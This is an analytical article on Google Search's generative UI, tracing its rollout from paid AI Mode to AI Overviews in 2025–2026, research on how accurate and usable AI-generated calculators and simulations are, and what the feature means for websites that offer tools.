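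Loading pages in advance may have affected the ratings in other ways. *Worth the Wait?* (2026), a study of AI text answers, found that people rated an answer lower when it appeared all at once than when the same answer appeared gradually. Among answers that appeared gradually, a longer wait did not detectably raise ratings and led people to ask fewer follow-up questions. If this holds for interfaces, loading pages in advance may have slightly lowered the ratings of every AI format while hiding the much larger drawback of waiting.

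In *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), reviewers made and changed bookings and orders using forms that a model generated live. In 85 of 100 tasks, at least two of the three reviewers found the wait for the form acceptable. But the researchers were paying them $30 an hour and had picked tasks on which the interfaces reliably worked. AI Mode now runs on faster Flash models, so generation in Search may take less time than it did in the study.

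### Almost no calculators among the prompts

The paper prints all 100 information-seeking prompts. Only one, "is 897 prime?", would clearly send a searcher to a calculator or converter under normal circumstances. A translation tool could partly handle another, which requests a French translation of a quotation with an explanation of each word. None of the prompts is a request for a loan payment, an exchange rate, a unit conversion, a tax estimate or a body-mass index.

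About ten more prompts ask for something the user can operate, such as a maze generator, a typing game, a colouring app for six-year-olds or a model of the solar system. These compete with tool pages in the broad sense, particularly small games and classroom simulations. Most of the prompts on the list are about famous people, history, travel plans, sports teams and shopping. For these, a generated page replaces an article, and raters could reasonably prefer it because it had better pictures and less text.

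The raters' preference for rich pages about Marie Curie may not apply at all to someone converting miles to kilometres, who wants a single number. It might apply to a loan calculator, since sliders and charts help people compare terms, but the accuracy of the figures matters more there than anything the raters considered.

The raters only said which answer they preferred, and Leviathan and colleagues don't report checking whether the tools calculated correctly. Raters would have had trouble noticing errors, because a page can show a wrong result without any sign that it's wrong. For example, the monthly payment on the earlier $300,000 mortgage at 6% is about $1,799, because lenders in the United States divide the annual rate by 12. If a model's code instead treated 6% as the rate after a year of monthly compounding, the monthly rate would be slightly lower and the page would show a payment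 of $1,768, which is $31 too low.

### Whether generated calculators get the sums right

*Which AI Chatbot Builds the Best Calculator?* is the most direct test, but Omni Calculator, which produced it, has a strong interest in the result because it runs a website with thousands of calculators and is also developing a tool for building them with AI. Its staff chose 20 calculators from the site and asked ChatGPT 5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to recreate each one from a single prompt, with one further prompt to fix any bugs. They compared the results with their own versions and scored accuracy and design.

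All three models did fairly well on simple requests. On the complex ones, ChatGPT scored 59%, Claude 41% and Gemini 19%. The testers took off extra points when a calculator looked professional but gave a wrong answer, which happened on 10% of complex prompts for both ChatGPT and Claude, and 20% for Gemini. These percentages suggest that there were only ten complex prompts, in which case Gemini produced two such calculators and the others one each. That is enough to show that the problem exists in 2026 models, but far too few prompts to rank them. Gemini also lost points because some of its calculators had no box to type in, so the user had to press a plus button repeatedly to reach a number.

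Omni Calculator's *Claude vs Gemini*, a follow-up with newer models, tested building finance calculators and answering finance questions directly as separate tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 89.4% for its calculators and 82.5% for its direct answers, while Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 68.8% for its calculators and 90% for its direct answers. Gemini's calculators lost some points for clumsy design, so the two scores aren't fully comparable. Even so, a model that can work out an answer may fail to build a tool that does, and a written answer from Gemini could be more reliable than its calculator. Both tests used chatbots, and Google may give its models more help in Search.

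Checking generated code before anyone uses it can make its results considerably more accurate. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote medical calculators, and a second, smaller model read patients' notes and entered the values. The final answers were right 73.27% of the time, and 86.73% of the time when GPT-5.5 could look up the medical rules on the web and repair its code after testing. The researchers didn't test the lookup and the repairs separately, and some of the remaining mistakes may come from the model that read the notes.

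Simulations have a similar weakness that is harder to see. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined files that AI models had written for MOOSE, a scientific simulation package. Of the runnable files from GPT-6 Sol, one of the newest models in any of these tests, 68% described different physics from what the user had asked for. Engineering simulations are much harder to write than a page about the pH scale, so the rate for Google's interfaces is probably far lower. But the result shows that "0% output errors" is weak evidence that a simulation is right.

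### Whether the controls work

A tool can also fail before it calculates anything. *HTMLCure* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 400 requests for web pages, 105 of them for apps and tools. Small programs open each page in a browser, then click, type and resize the window to check whether the page responds as requested. Pages by GPT-5.4 passed 42.7% of the 6,000 tests, and pages by Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 37.0%.

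Gemini failed 63% of the tests, but Qwen3.5-4B, a tiny model, passed 35.4% of them, almost as many as Gemini. On another benchmark of small web apps, the two were much further apart, with Gemini scoring 80.5 and Qwen 48.2. Because the tests barely separate such different models, much of what they measure is probably strictness about details, and the 63% doesn't mean that 63% of Gemini's tools are broken. It is safer to conclude that pages which look fine in a screenshot often stop working when someone uses them, even when the best models build them.

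In *When Interfaces Speak*, four models, including Claude Opus 5, each built forms for 300 booking and shopping tasks, and a program played the user. Of the 1,200 attempts, 800 failed. In 52% of the failures, the simulated user never managed a valid interaction with the form, and in another 44.5% the system ended up with the wrong details. One form let the user pick only one hotel when the task called for two. Another fixed the cabin class at Economy for a traveller who wanted Premium Economy. Some failures came from the simulated user's mistakes or from a very strict comparison of the final records, so real people would probably do better.

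Tools that have to save data perform worst. *LiveUIBench* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 500 tasks that involved building an app, using it, changing the request and coming back later, with simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Spotify. Gemini 3.8 Flash produced apps that opened properly in 463 of the tasks but completed only 12.4% of the 500 from start to finish. The best model, Grok 4.6, completed 19.6%. The strongest models usually failed when the user first submitted something. These results are more relevant to the trackers and dashboards that Google has promised for Search than to mortgage calculators, which don't need to save data or connect to other services.

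In *Harnessing Generative UI for Education*, Google researchers Kovshov, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) used Gemini to build teaching simulations with five levels of increasing difficulty. Automatic checks looked for visual faults, goals that students couldn't reach, wrong readings and broken mechanics. Only 3.5% of the simulations passed every check at the first attempt. The system fed the faults back to the model and had it try again, and after ten rounds 69.3% passed.

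Teachers then judged simulations on 40 topics, all of which had passed the checks, and accepted 86% of the simulations. The topics included the pH scale, which is Google's example for AI Overviews. Chemistry was among the best-rated subjects. Gemini can evidently make good simulations if it has time for repeated repairs. Someone waiting for a search result doesn't have time for ten rounds of repairs, although a simple visual would have far fewer checks to pass than a five-level lesson.

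### Whether people get more done

When the forms in *When Interfaces Speak* worked, they shortened conversations. Six reviewers completed the same 100 tasks, with three using text and three using a form for each task. They needed an average of 3.4 exchanges with the system when using text and 1.2 when using forms. The measure favours forms, because filling in eight boxes and pressing "submit" counts as one exchange, and the researchers didn't report whether people finished sooner. But it does reflect the main attraction of a calculator over a chatbot, which is that the user can see everything the tool needs and enter it at once.

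For the owner of a tool page, a comparison with an existing tool would be more useful than one with a chatbot. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) comes closest. It compared model-generated apps for changing behaviour with a standard app that was the same for everybody. No generated app did better or worse than the standard one on any outcome, though people felt that an app was more their own when the model had built it around a profile they had written in a few minutes.

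## November 2025 to July 2026: from paying subscribers to everyone

When generative UI launched in Google Search on 18 November 2025, it was available only to Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States. They had to open AI Mode and choose a different model from a menu, where 9to5Google reported that the option was called "Thinking: 3 Pro reasoning and generative layouts". By August 2026, Google was offering generative UI free to anyone in the world who searched in English. Americans had free access much earlier, although some accounts of the rollout leave this out.

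### Free access in the United States from December 2025

At the launch, Reid promised that everyone in the United States would soon have Gemini 3 in AI Mode, with higher usage limits for subscribers. Google expanded abroad first, offering the menu option in English to Pro and Ultra subscribers in nearly 120 countries and territories, according to its post *Gemini 3 and Nano Banana Pro in Search are coming to more*. Android Central's *Google expands Gemini 3 and Nano Banana Pro availability for AI Mode* dated this change to 1 December and confirmed that people still had to pay. A few days earlier, Google had begun using Gemini 3 automatically for some AI Mode queries, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 3 & Nano Banana Pro In AI Mode* (2025) reported. Some people may therefore have received a generated interface without using the menu.

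On 17 December, Google extended free access to Gemini 3 Pro in Search to "everyone in the U.S." It said that selecting "Thinking with 3 Pro" in AI Mode would give users layouts with interactive tools and simulations, "generated specifically for you on-the-fly". In a YouTube caption five days later, Google (2025) repeated that everyone in the country had the model and said it was "unlocking Generative UI".

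Search Engine Journal's August 2026 history of the rollout skips from subscriber access in November 2025 to Google's promise of free access in May 2026. The omission is understandable, because Google's May announcement described free access as still to come. Search Engine Journal does point out that in November Google required a subscription for the Gemini 3 Pro model but never said that generative UI itself required one. In practice this made little difference, since Gemini 3 Pro wrote the interfaces.

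In December, free users had lower limits than subscribers and had to change the model themselves. On the same day, Google made the faster Gemini 3 Flash the default in AI Mode worldwide, but its announcement mentioned generated tools only in connection with Pro. Most people leave default settings alone, so probably only a small fraction of AI Mode's users saw a generated interface that winter. Someone who wanted a free alternative to a website's mortgage calculator had to go to AI Mode, open a menu, pick the slower model and describe the problem. If a calculator site lost visitors in early 2026, generated interfaces are unlikely to be the main reason.

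### From fixed layouts to written rules

The day after free access began in the United States, Google released its podcast with Stein and Bell, the product and design leads for Search. Bell said that her team used to lay out answers by creating "static experiences", which the model then had to fill. Designers would ask why the model couldn't make a word bold or get the spacing right. According to PPC Land, the older method required engineers to build a template for each type of information.

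Getting earlier models to depart from a template was also laborious. To make one insert a graph whenever an answer contained a series of numbers, Google had to train it further, adjusting the numerical weights that determine its behaviour. Stein said that Gemini 3 follows written instructions well enough for the team to state the rule in words and link to a document of design principles. Google can then change how its answers look by editing that document.

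Stein gave the example of asking for something to explain lift to his daughter. The model made a small window with arrows flowing over a wing, and sliders that changed the wing and showed the resulting lift. Bell and her daughter had asked how cars work and got a moving piston with fuel going in and exhaust coming out. These are employees' favourite examples, so they are weak evidence of typical quality, but they show the kind of query that generative UI made possible.

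Google's staff had to build a template only once, but this approach takes computing and waiting time for every query. Bell said her team also had to design what people see while they wait. AI Mode marks where a visual will appear and shows messages about what the model is doing, so that people know something is coming. She expected Google to shorten the delay. The podcast's host, Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind, said that Gemini 3 Flash had been about three times faster in some of the company's internal tests.

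### The announcement at Google I/O

At its developer conference in May 2026, Google made Gemini 3.5 Flash the default model in AI Mode worldwide and said that generative UI would be "available for everyone in Search this summer, free of charge". The new model would write the interfaces using Antigravity. Google's examples of their use were understanding astrophysics and seeing how a watch works.

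Google's promise of free access changed nothing for Americans who already used the Pro option. It mattered more to nonsubscribers in other countries and to the much larger number of people everywhere who never open the model menu. Google didn't mention this second group, but it was basing generative UI on the model that everyone in AI Mode now got by default.

Google could use a Flash model for this work because Flash had become much better at it. Flash models are the faster and usually cheaper versions of Gemini, and Google had previously relied on the larger Pro version for generated interfaces. *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), a review by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, gave 3.5 Flash an Elo score of 1656 on a set of realistic work tasks, against 1314 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1204 for Gemini 3 Flash. By the Elo formula, 3.5 Flash should win about 88% of comparisons with 3.1 Pro. The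 tasks were not requests for calculators, but Google also said that the model "generates richer, more interactive web UIs and graphics".

Antigravity began as a product for programmers. Its core is a harness, the software around a model that lets it carry out a job in many steps. In the version Google sells to developers, the model can plan a task, run its code in an isolated environment, manage files, fetch live data from the web and hand parts of the job to other agents. A model working this way can detect that a calculator it wrote crashes and fix it before anyone sees it, whereas the research prototype had only its post-processors for repairs.

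Repeated rounds of repairs greatly improved Google's teaching simulations, but each round takes time. Google hasn't said how many of Antigravity's steps run when someone searches for how a watch works, or whether the model tests the result.

### What an interface costs in seconds and cents

Speed and cost matter more once a feature runs on ordinary searches. The research prototype made users wait a minute or more, which a subscriber who chose a "Thinking" model may accept but someone who typed two words into the search box probably won't.

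The minimum wait depends on the length of the code and the speed of the model. If an interface takes *N* tokens to write, the model produces *s* tokens a second, and a million tokens cost *p* dollars, then

time = *N* / *s*, and cost = *N* × *p* / 1,000,000

Suppose a fairly simple tool takes 5,000 tokens, or a few hundred lines of code. The table applies the formulas to three models Google has used in Search, using speeds measured by Artificial Analysis and the prices outside developers pay.

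| Model | Tokens per second | Price per million output tokens | Time for 5,000 tokens | Cost for 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 165 | $3.00 | 30 seconds | 1.5 cents |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 280 | $9.00 | 18 seconds | 4.5 cents |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 350 | $2.50 | 14 seconds | 1.25 cents |

The real wait would be longer because the model also has to plan the tool and look up facts. The instructions it reads first add very little to the cost. At 3.5 Flash's input price, 3,000 words of instructions cost roughly 0.6 cents, and a 90% discount for repeated text would reduce that to less than a tenth of a cent, since the instructions are the same for every query. Google's own costs are presumably lower than its prices.

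Gemini 3.5 Flash was therefore faster than its predecessor but more expensive. Artificial Analysis spent $1,552 running its full set of tests on the model, 5.5 times as much as on Gemini 3 Flash and 75% more than on Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though Pro costs more per token. The two Flash models produced about the same amount of output, but the newer one processed far more input, mainly because it took more turns in the agent tests, and an agent has to process its earlier work again at each turn. Generated interfaces that Antigravity checks and repairs could become expensive in the same way. In *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, the programmer Willison found it interesting that Google was putting a model with such a price increase into so many free products.

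Each change of model in Search during 2026 increased speed, but 3.5 Flash cost more than the model before it, and a cheaper model arrived only in July. PPC Land (2026) describes all of these changes as moves towards both speed and lower unit cost. Google announced in *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* that Flash-Lite was "rolling out in Google Search", but did not specify where. Rajan Patel of Google then said it would be one of several models that handle searches, "depending on the question", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Using Latest Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026). Neither statement mentions generated interfaces. Still, Flash-Lite scores higher than Gemini 3 Flash on a difficult coding test (54.2% to 49.6%) and is twice as fast, so Google could plausibly use it for a simple converter and a larger model for a simulation of an orbiting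 planet.

Small differences in cost matter at Google's scale. If each of the 2.5 billion monthly users that Pichai reported for AI Overviews saw one new 5,000-token interface a month, generating them would cost about $112 million a month at list prices with 3.5 Flash and $31 million with Flash-Lite. Google could avoid much of this cost by generating an interface for a popular search like "ph scale" once and showing it to everyone, though it hasn't said whether it does.

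Subscribers kept some advantages after free access spread. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header* that, in November 2026, Pro subscribers could use AI Mode with Gemini 4 Carbon, a newer model that Google had reserved for Ultra subscribers. Google had also stopped showing the model's name at the top of AI Mode. This makes generated interfaces harder to test from outside, because testers can't easily tell which model wrote a faulty calculator.

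### Mini apps for tasks that last for weeks

In May 2026, Google promised lasting dashboards and trackers, which it called "mini apps", and suggested using them to plan a wedding or manage a house move. The fitness tracker in its announcement would draw on current information such as reviews, maps and local weather.

A one-off interface only has to work until its user closes it, but a mini app has to store its user's data. Someone comparing two loans can retype the figures next week, while a couple planning a wedding can't re-enter 120 guests every time they open the page. Storing data makes later changes to the app riskier. If the couple ask for a column for dietary requirements, the model has to add it without losing guests or mixing up their replies. Current models struggle with this kind of work, as the LiveUIBench results showed.

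Mini apps also need data that stays current. In the December podcast, Stein wished for a model that could work out on its own how to use Google's internal systems, such as those behind Google Finance, which implies that engineers still had to build each connection at the time. Maps and reviews for the fitness tracker are easier to provide because Google already runs services that supply them.

At the same event, Google announced "information agents" for Search, which are easy to confuse with mini apps. According to Google's *Catch up on 12 major I/O 2026 moments* (2026), a user creates an agent by adding "keep me updated" to a search. The agent watches the web in the background and sends a report when something changes, for example when a new flat comes up for rent. A mini app is a tool that the user operates, so it competes more directly with websites that offer budget planners, habit trackers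 and similar tools, often in exchange for a sign-up.

Google said in May that mini apps would arrive "in the coming months", starting with Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States. It's unclear whether they have. When Google announced new study features on 19 August, it described quizzes, notebooks and generated files but didn't mention mini apps, although a mini app for tracking revision would have been an obvious one to offer students at the start of a school year.

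## August 2026: generated interfaces reach AI Overviews

On 19 August 2026, in a post about study tools for the new school year, Verma announced that generative UI had "launched globally in English in AI Mode" and had "started rolling out as well in AI Overviews". The AI Mode launch completed an expansion that began with American subscribers nine months earlier. Before the AI Overviews rollout, people had to enter AI Mode or open the Gemini app to get a generated interface.

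Google usually releases a Search feature to a growing share of users or queries over days or months, so a feature that has "started rolling out" may not have reached everyone yet. In late August, one person who searched for "ph scale" might have seen an interactive answer while another saw an ordinary AI Overview.

### From "ph scale" to citrus fruits

In Verma's example, a student who types "ph scale" into the ordinary search box "quickly" gets an interactive visual. Google's image of it, reproduced by Search Engine Journal, shows vinegar on the scale. When the student asks to see citrus fruits on the same scale, the search moves into AI Mode, which builds a new version.

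Some chemistry explains why the follow-up needs a different tool. The pH of a liquid depends on its concentration of hydrogen ions, written [H⁺] and measured in moles per litre:

pH = −log₁₀ [H⁺]

Each step down the scale therefore means ten times as many hydrogen ions. Lemon juice has a pH of about 2 and a sweet orange about 4, so citrus fruits take up only about a seventh of a scale that runs from 0 to 14. On a general chart, the two would look almost equally acidic, even though lemon juice has about a hundred times the orange's concentration of hydrogen ions. A tool made for citrus fruits can stretch out that part of the scale.

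A student who searches for "ph scale" hasn't asked for a tool and might want a definition, a diagram to copy or the pH of one liquid, but Google decides that an interactive visual would help. Ordinary links still appear further down the page, so a chemistry website with its own pH tool has some chance of a visit. Once the student asks about citrus fruits, that list of results is gone, and the website's chance of a visit depends on being one of the supporting links in AI Mode.

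Verma's "quickly" also suggests that Google has shortened the wait since the research prototype, perhaps with a faster model, a simpler tool or a saved copy. Saving copies would be a change from the prototype. Search Engine Journal points out that Google's researchers called generated interfaces "ephemeral", meaning the system makes them for one prompt and doesn't store them. Google would gain less from saving the citrus version than the basic one, because fewer people would ask for exactly the same thing.

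### Practice quizzes with content from four companies

Google also announced practice quizzes in the same post. They are free and available worldwide in English, in both AI Overviews and AI Mode. Students can ask for a quiz on any subject, and Verma suggests one on the most common SAT vocabulary. Search responds with an interactive quiz that explains each answer and links to further reading.

Students can also use the quizzes to prepare for nine standardised exams. Six are American: the SAT and ACT for university admission, the AP exams for university-level courses taken at school, the GRE for graduate study, the LSAT for law school and the MCAT for medical school. India's JEE and NEET select students for engineering and medical degrees, and Brazil's ENEM is a national university entrance exam. Students take the ENEM in Portuguese, so a quiz in English is of limited use to most of them.

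For these exams, Google uses content from The Princeton Review, Careers360, PhysicsWallah and Akira Enem. Verma calls this content trusted and authoritative, and says it ensures that students study material relevant to their exam. He doesn't say which company covers which exam or what the companies receive in return. It's also unclear whether students see the companies' own questions or new ones that a model generates from them.

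Google didn't need a partner for the pH tool because the formula and the values for vinegar and lemon juice are public, and a model can write the rest of the tool. But no formula can determine which words the SAT is likely to test or how hard an MCAT question should be. Test-prep companies learn this from past exams and their own students' results. A model could write plausible questions without that knowledge, but if the questions were too easy or the answer key was wrong, the student would probably not notice until the real exam.

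The partners' content covers only some of the quizzes. Verma mentions it in connection with the exams, so the questions in a quiz on the French Revolution presumably come from the model and the web pages it finds. A quiz may also need less generated code than a pH tool, because every multiple-choice quiz can use the same layout and buttons. Google's designers used similar templates before generative UI. This might be why Google could offer quizzes to everyone in AI Overviews on the same day that it was just starting to release generative UI there, though it hasn't explained how the quizzes work.

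The post also announced a Lens feature that coaches students through a problem they have photographed, notebooks in AI Mode for organising course materials, and study documents that Search creates from uploaded notes.

### What Google left out

Google gave much less detail about generated interfaces in AI Overviews than about those in AI Mode.

| | AI Mode | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Stage on 19 August | Launched | Rollout started |
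| Countries | Worldwide | Not stated |
| Language | English | Not stated |
| What leads to an interface | The model decides, or the user describes a tool | The model decides |
| Share of answers with an interface | Not stated | Not stated |
| End of the rollout | Already complete | Not stated |

Verma uses the words "globally in English" only for AI Mode. English is also the most likely language for generated interfaces in AI Overviews, because Google's examples are in English and AI Mode's interfaces started in English.

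The lack of a list of queries is a bigger problem for website owners. Google shows AI Overviews where its systems find that generative AI can be "especially helpful", and the model adds a tool on much the same basis. The owner of a chemistry website can't tell from either rule which searches to watch. Google has confirmed "ph scale", but the owner can only guess about "ph of vinegar" or "buffer solution calculator".

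Google may not have a list to publish. A model that judges each query separately could answer one phrasing of a question with an interface and another with a paragraph, and its choices could change whenever Google updates the model or its instructions. Google could still publish how often interfaces appear or examples of the subjects that most often lead to one, but it has done neither.

Search Engine Journal published conflicting reports on when the rollout would end. On 19 August, Matt Southern reported that Google expected full availability in AI Overviews "in the coming weeks". Two days later, he wrote that the announcement didn't specify an end date. Google's post supports the later article, because it uses "coming weeks" only for the Lens feature and gives no date for generative UI. Southern may have accidentally applied the Lens schedule to generative UI, or Google may have told him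 something that it didn't publish. In either case, Google has no public deadline for the rollout.

### The rollout from September to December

As of early December 2026, Google doesn't appear to have announced that generative UI is fully available in AI Overviews. Its 1 September summary, *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026), mentions the interactive visuals again but adds no date or new languages.

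The best evidence of interactive tools for purposes other than studying came a week later. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Get A Character Counter Tool* (2026) reported that searches for variations of "character counter" brought up a working counter inside an AI Overview. People use these counters to check that a text fits a limit, such as one in an application form. Damir B, who spotted the tool, predicted that wordcounter.net and similar sites would "suffer heavily".

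It isn't clear whether a model wrote the counter. Search Engine Roundtable calls it a widget and compares it with the weather and dictionary results that Google has shown for years, so Google's staff may have built it in advance. But a generated counter that Google had saved and reused would look the same to a searcher. A tester could learn more by asking for an unusual counter, such as one that ignores spaces and turns red after 155 characters. If the counter changed to match, a model probably wrote it. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

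A prebuilt word counter competes with wordcounter.net as much as a generated one does. The difference matters more to the owners of other small tools, such as random-name pickers and tip calculators. If a model wrote the counter, Google's versions of those tools could also appear in AI Overviews without anyone at Google deciding to add them, whereas if Google's staff built it, they would have to build the others too.

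#### A new model in November

On 12 November, *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Stein, 2026) announced a new model for Search users worldwide. Google called it the biggest model upgrade to Search yet and promised more images, comparison tables and custom tools, according to *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide* (Newsroom America, 2026).

The upgrade affects AI Mode more than AI Overviews. *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reported that Hydrogen became the default model in AI Mode, while Google uses it in AI Overviews for the hardest questions. Most people wouldn't call "ph scale" or "character counter" a hard question, so a different model may handle those searches. Google could also treat any query that needs a working program as hard, but it hasn't explained how it decides. The promised tools may be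 mainly for AI Mode as well, since the Ukrainian news report *Оновлення пошуку Google обіцяє кращі відповіді на найскладніші запитання* (Сизов, 2026) places them there.

Speed may matter as much as intelligence for generated interfaces. *What Gemini 4 Hydrogen means for your Google searches* (Owen, 2026) relays Google's claim that Gemini 4 Hydrogen finishes tasks 2.5 times faster than its predecessor, Gemini 3.8 Flash. If Hydrogen also writes interfaces 2.5 times as fast, a tool that took 15 seconds would take 6. That is still slower than opening most calculator websites, but someone might wait 6 seconds for a tool that fits their question exactly.

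Owen also describes one of Stein's examples, which first appeared in The Verge. Search answered a technical question by generating an animated driving simulation that the user could control. Google is evidently using generated interfaces for more than schoolwork. Owen doesn't specify whether the simulation appeared in AI Mode or an AI Overview.

#### Languages other than English

Sood (2026), in *Google brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search with smarter answers*, told readers to expect interactive tools in every language that AI Mode supports, which suggests that the tools are now available in many more languages. In Newsroom America's narrower summary of the same announcement, Google said that Hydrogen's better understanding of language applies to all of AI Mode's languages. That would help someone who asks a question in Portuguese, but it doesn't mean that the answer will include a tool.

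Sood may have combined Google's separate points about visuals and languages. Even if the broader reading is right, it concerns AI Mode. Google still hasn't named the languages in which AI Overviews can include a generated interface.

#### No count of how often interfaces appear

Outside firms don't seem to have published any estimate of how many AI Overviews contain a generated interface. Similarweb and Semrush estimate how often AI Overviews appear by checking the results for many queries. To count interfaces, they would also have to detect whether an answer has working controls and distinguish generated tools from prebuilt widgets, which is difficult even for a person looking at the screen.

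Website owners can check their own queries, but finding nothing may not mean much. If a share *p* of searches produces an interface, the chance that *n* independent searches all fail to produce one is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If 3% of searches showed a generated interface, a site owner who checked 100 searches would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none. So an owner who sees none in 100 searches can be fairly confident only that the true share is below about 3%. Even a 1% share would mean a lot of generated tools for a feature with more than 2.5 billion monthly users.

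The owner's searches may not be typical either. During a rollout, Google can show a feature in one account or browser but not in another, so a hundred searches on the same computer could all miss an interface that other people see. Repeating the same queries every few weeks on several devices and accounts would be a better check.

### AI Overviews that open at full length

About a week after the announcement, Google began to show some AI Overviews in full instead of the usual short extract with a "Show more" button. On 27 August, the search specialist Chris Long posted an example in which the "Ask anything" box for follow-up questions was also visible from the start. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Testing Making AI Overviews Into AI Mode Responses*, got the same result the next day and noted that the full overview pushed the ordinary links "way down lower on the page".

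Schwartz described the change as a test. By 31 August, Schoon's *Google is making AI Overviews even bigger on some search queries* (2026) described it as "now widely applied", though still only for some queries. None of the reports measured how far the links moved or identified the queries Google had chosen.

The full-length version makes AI Overviews work more like AI Mode, because the longer answer and the follow-up box both appear when the page loads. Schwartz's *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries* (2026) compares this to having AI Mode inside the main search page. People still have to type a follow-up to enter AI Mode, but they no longer have to look for the box.

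This could make a generated interface more effective at keeping people on Google. A chart with three sliders takes up more space than a sentence, so a short extract might leave some of it hidden behind the button. At full length, the searcher would see the whole tool before reaching any website's link. The student in Verma's example could also ask about citrus fruits straight away. These effects are likely but unconfirmed, because no published report has shown that Google expands the same AI Overviews that contain generated interfaces. An expanded text-only answer also pushes a calculator website down the page, but it doesn't give the searcher a calculator.

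### Generated images in July, August and November

*Google Adds Image Generation To AI Overviews, Revamps Images* (Southern, 2026) reported on 14 July that Google would also roll out image generation in AI Overviews over the following weeks. In August, Google stopped showing generated images in some AI Overviews after a controversy, but they reappeared for some users in November.

*Google AI Overviews AI-Generated Images Coming Back* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Stein, who said in August that Google had ended "a small experiment" and that this was not the feature it had announced in July. The July feature uses Nano Banana, Google's image generator, and works only when a user explicitly asks for an image. Stein's distinction implies that the experiment had shown generated images to people who hadn't asked for them. Schwartz's own account is roughly that Google launched a feature, withdrew it and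 brought it back.

The November images look more like the July feature. Schwartz got an image in some browsers, while in others the AI Overview showed a message saying it couldn't generate images directly. This suggests he had asked for a picture each time. He thought the change was probably connected to Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which had arrived the day before, but Google hadn't confirmed this.

An image that appears only on request affects few searches and hardly competes with a calculator. Generated interfaces in AI Overviews can appear without being requested, as the "ph scale" example shows.

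## Which websites' tools could be replaced

Google's pH visual needs only a public formula and a few published values. Many websites' tools need more, such as private data or a connection to a bank. In Search Engine Journal, Matt Southern used this difference to estimate which tools Google could replace.

He argued that generated interfaces "compete with the pages people use", whereas the written summaries in AI Overviews compete with pages people read. Google's research system produces a single web page, so he expected it to most easily match tools that apply public mathematics to ordinary inputs, such as mortgage calculators, unit converters and classroom simulations. Tools that rely on private data, require a login or connect to outside systems would be much harder to reproduce.

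Two days earlier, Southern had named comparison tools, along with calculators and converters, as likely to face more competition. By his later test, how exposed a comparison tool is depends on what it compares. A page needs only arithmetic to compare two loans the user has typed in, but it needs lenders' prices to compare what twenty of them would charge that user.

### A mortgage calculator and a mortgage

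Suppose someone is choosing between two $300,000 loans, one for 30 years at 6% and the other for 15 years at 5.5%. The monthly payments are about $1,799 and $2,451, calculated with the same repayment formula that a prebuilt mortgage widget uses. Multiplying each payment by the number of months and subtracting the amount borrowed gives the total interest. The table also includes a 15-year loan at 6%, to separate the effect of the term from that of the rate.

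| Loan of $300,000 | Monthly payment | Total paid | Total interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years at 6% | $1,799 | $647,515 | $347,515 |
| 15 years at 6% | $2,532 | $455,683 | $155,683 |
| 15 years at 5.5% | $2,451 | $441,225 | $141,225 |

The 15-year loan at 5.5% costs $653 more a month than the 30-year loan and saves about $206,000 in interest. Roughly $192,000 of the saving comes from the shorter term and only $14,000 from the lower rate.

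The searcher supplies the amount, rates and terms for these calculations, and the formula is in any finance textbook. A publisher's calculator and a generated one give the same answer if both are correct, so the publisher can compete only on things like speed, design and reputation.

But the searcher also had to supply the 6% and the 5.5%, and a calculator can't show whether any lender would offer those rates. Google can find average advertised rates through web search, but a lender's actual offer depends on the borrower's credit history, income, deposit and choice of property. A lender-comparison page collects these details, works out which lenders would accept the borrower, shows their current quotes and passes an application to the one the borrower picks, all of which requires agreements with lenders. A model could easily generate the same form, but without those agreements the form couldn't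 send the application to a lender.

Lenders' quotes are more useful to the borrower than the payment calculation. If the first lender they tried charged 6.5% for the 30-year loan instead of 6%, they would pay $1,896 a month and about $35,000 more over the full term.

A loan comparison site could lose business to a calculator generated by Google. Many borrowers probably use a calculator before they ask for quotes, and the site earns its referral fee only at the end of that process. If borrowers use Google's calculator instead, the site can still offer quotes, but it has to find another way to attract them.

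### Who answers for a wrong result

Southern's test is about what Google can build. Searchers also have reason to care who would be responsible for a mistake, and that varies a good deal between kinds of tools.

Unit converters have the least protection. A mile is exactly 1.609344 kilometres, and Google's prebuilt converter has competed with these sites since 2012, so a generated version changes little for common units. It could matter more for conversions Google never built a widget for, such as cups of flour to grams, which requires a typical weight for flour as well as a fixed constant. Mistakes usually do little harm and are easy to check. A website owner can fix a converter for everybody after one complaint. A generated converter may exist for only one person, so Google would have to change the model or its instructions to prevent the same mistake in future ones.

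Body-mass index (BMI) is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, so someone who weighs 70 kg and is 1.75 m tall has a BMI of 22.9. A model is unlikely to get the division wrong, but it could easily misinterpret the result. A BMI of 22 is in the healthy range for an adult, but a ten-year-old with that BMI counts as overweight on American growth charts, which take age and sex into account. A careful health site asks for the user's age and may name the doctor who reviewed the page, so the doctor and the publisher have reputations to lose. A generated tool has no such reviewer, and although it might cite the health authority whose thresholds it uses, the authority hasn't checked the tool.

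*Generative UI reshapes design practice not design relevance* (2026), a workshop paper, concludes that designers who use generative UI must remain accountable for the results and attend to requirements it can overlook, including regulatory ones. A company can do this by having a designer correct a generated draft before release. In Search, the person who asked the question is the first to see the generated tool.

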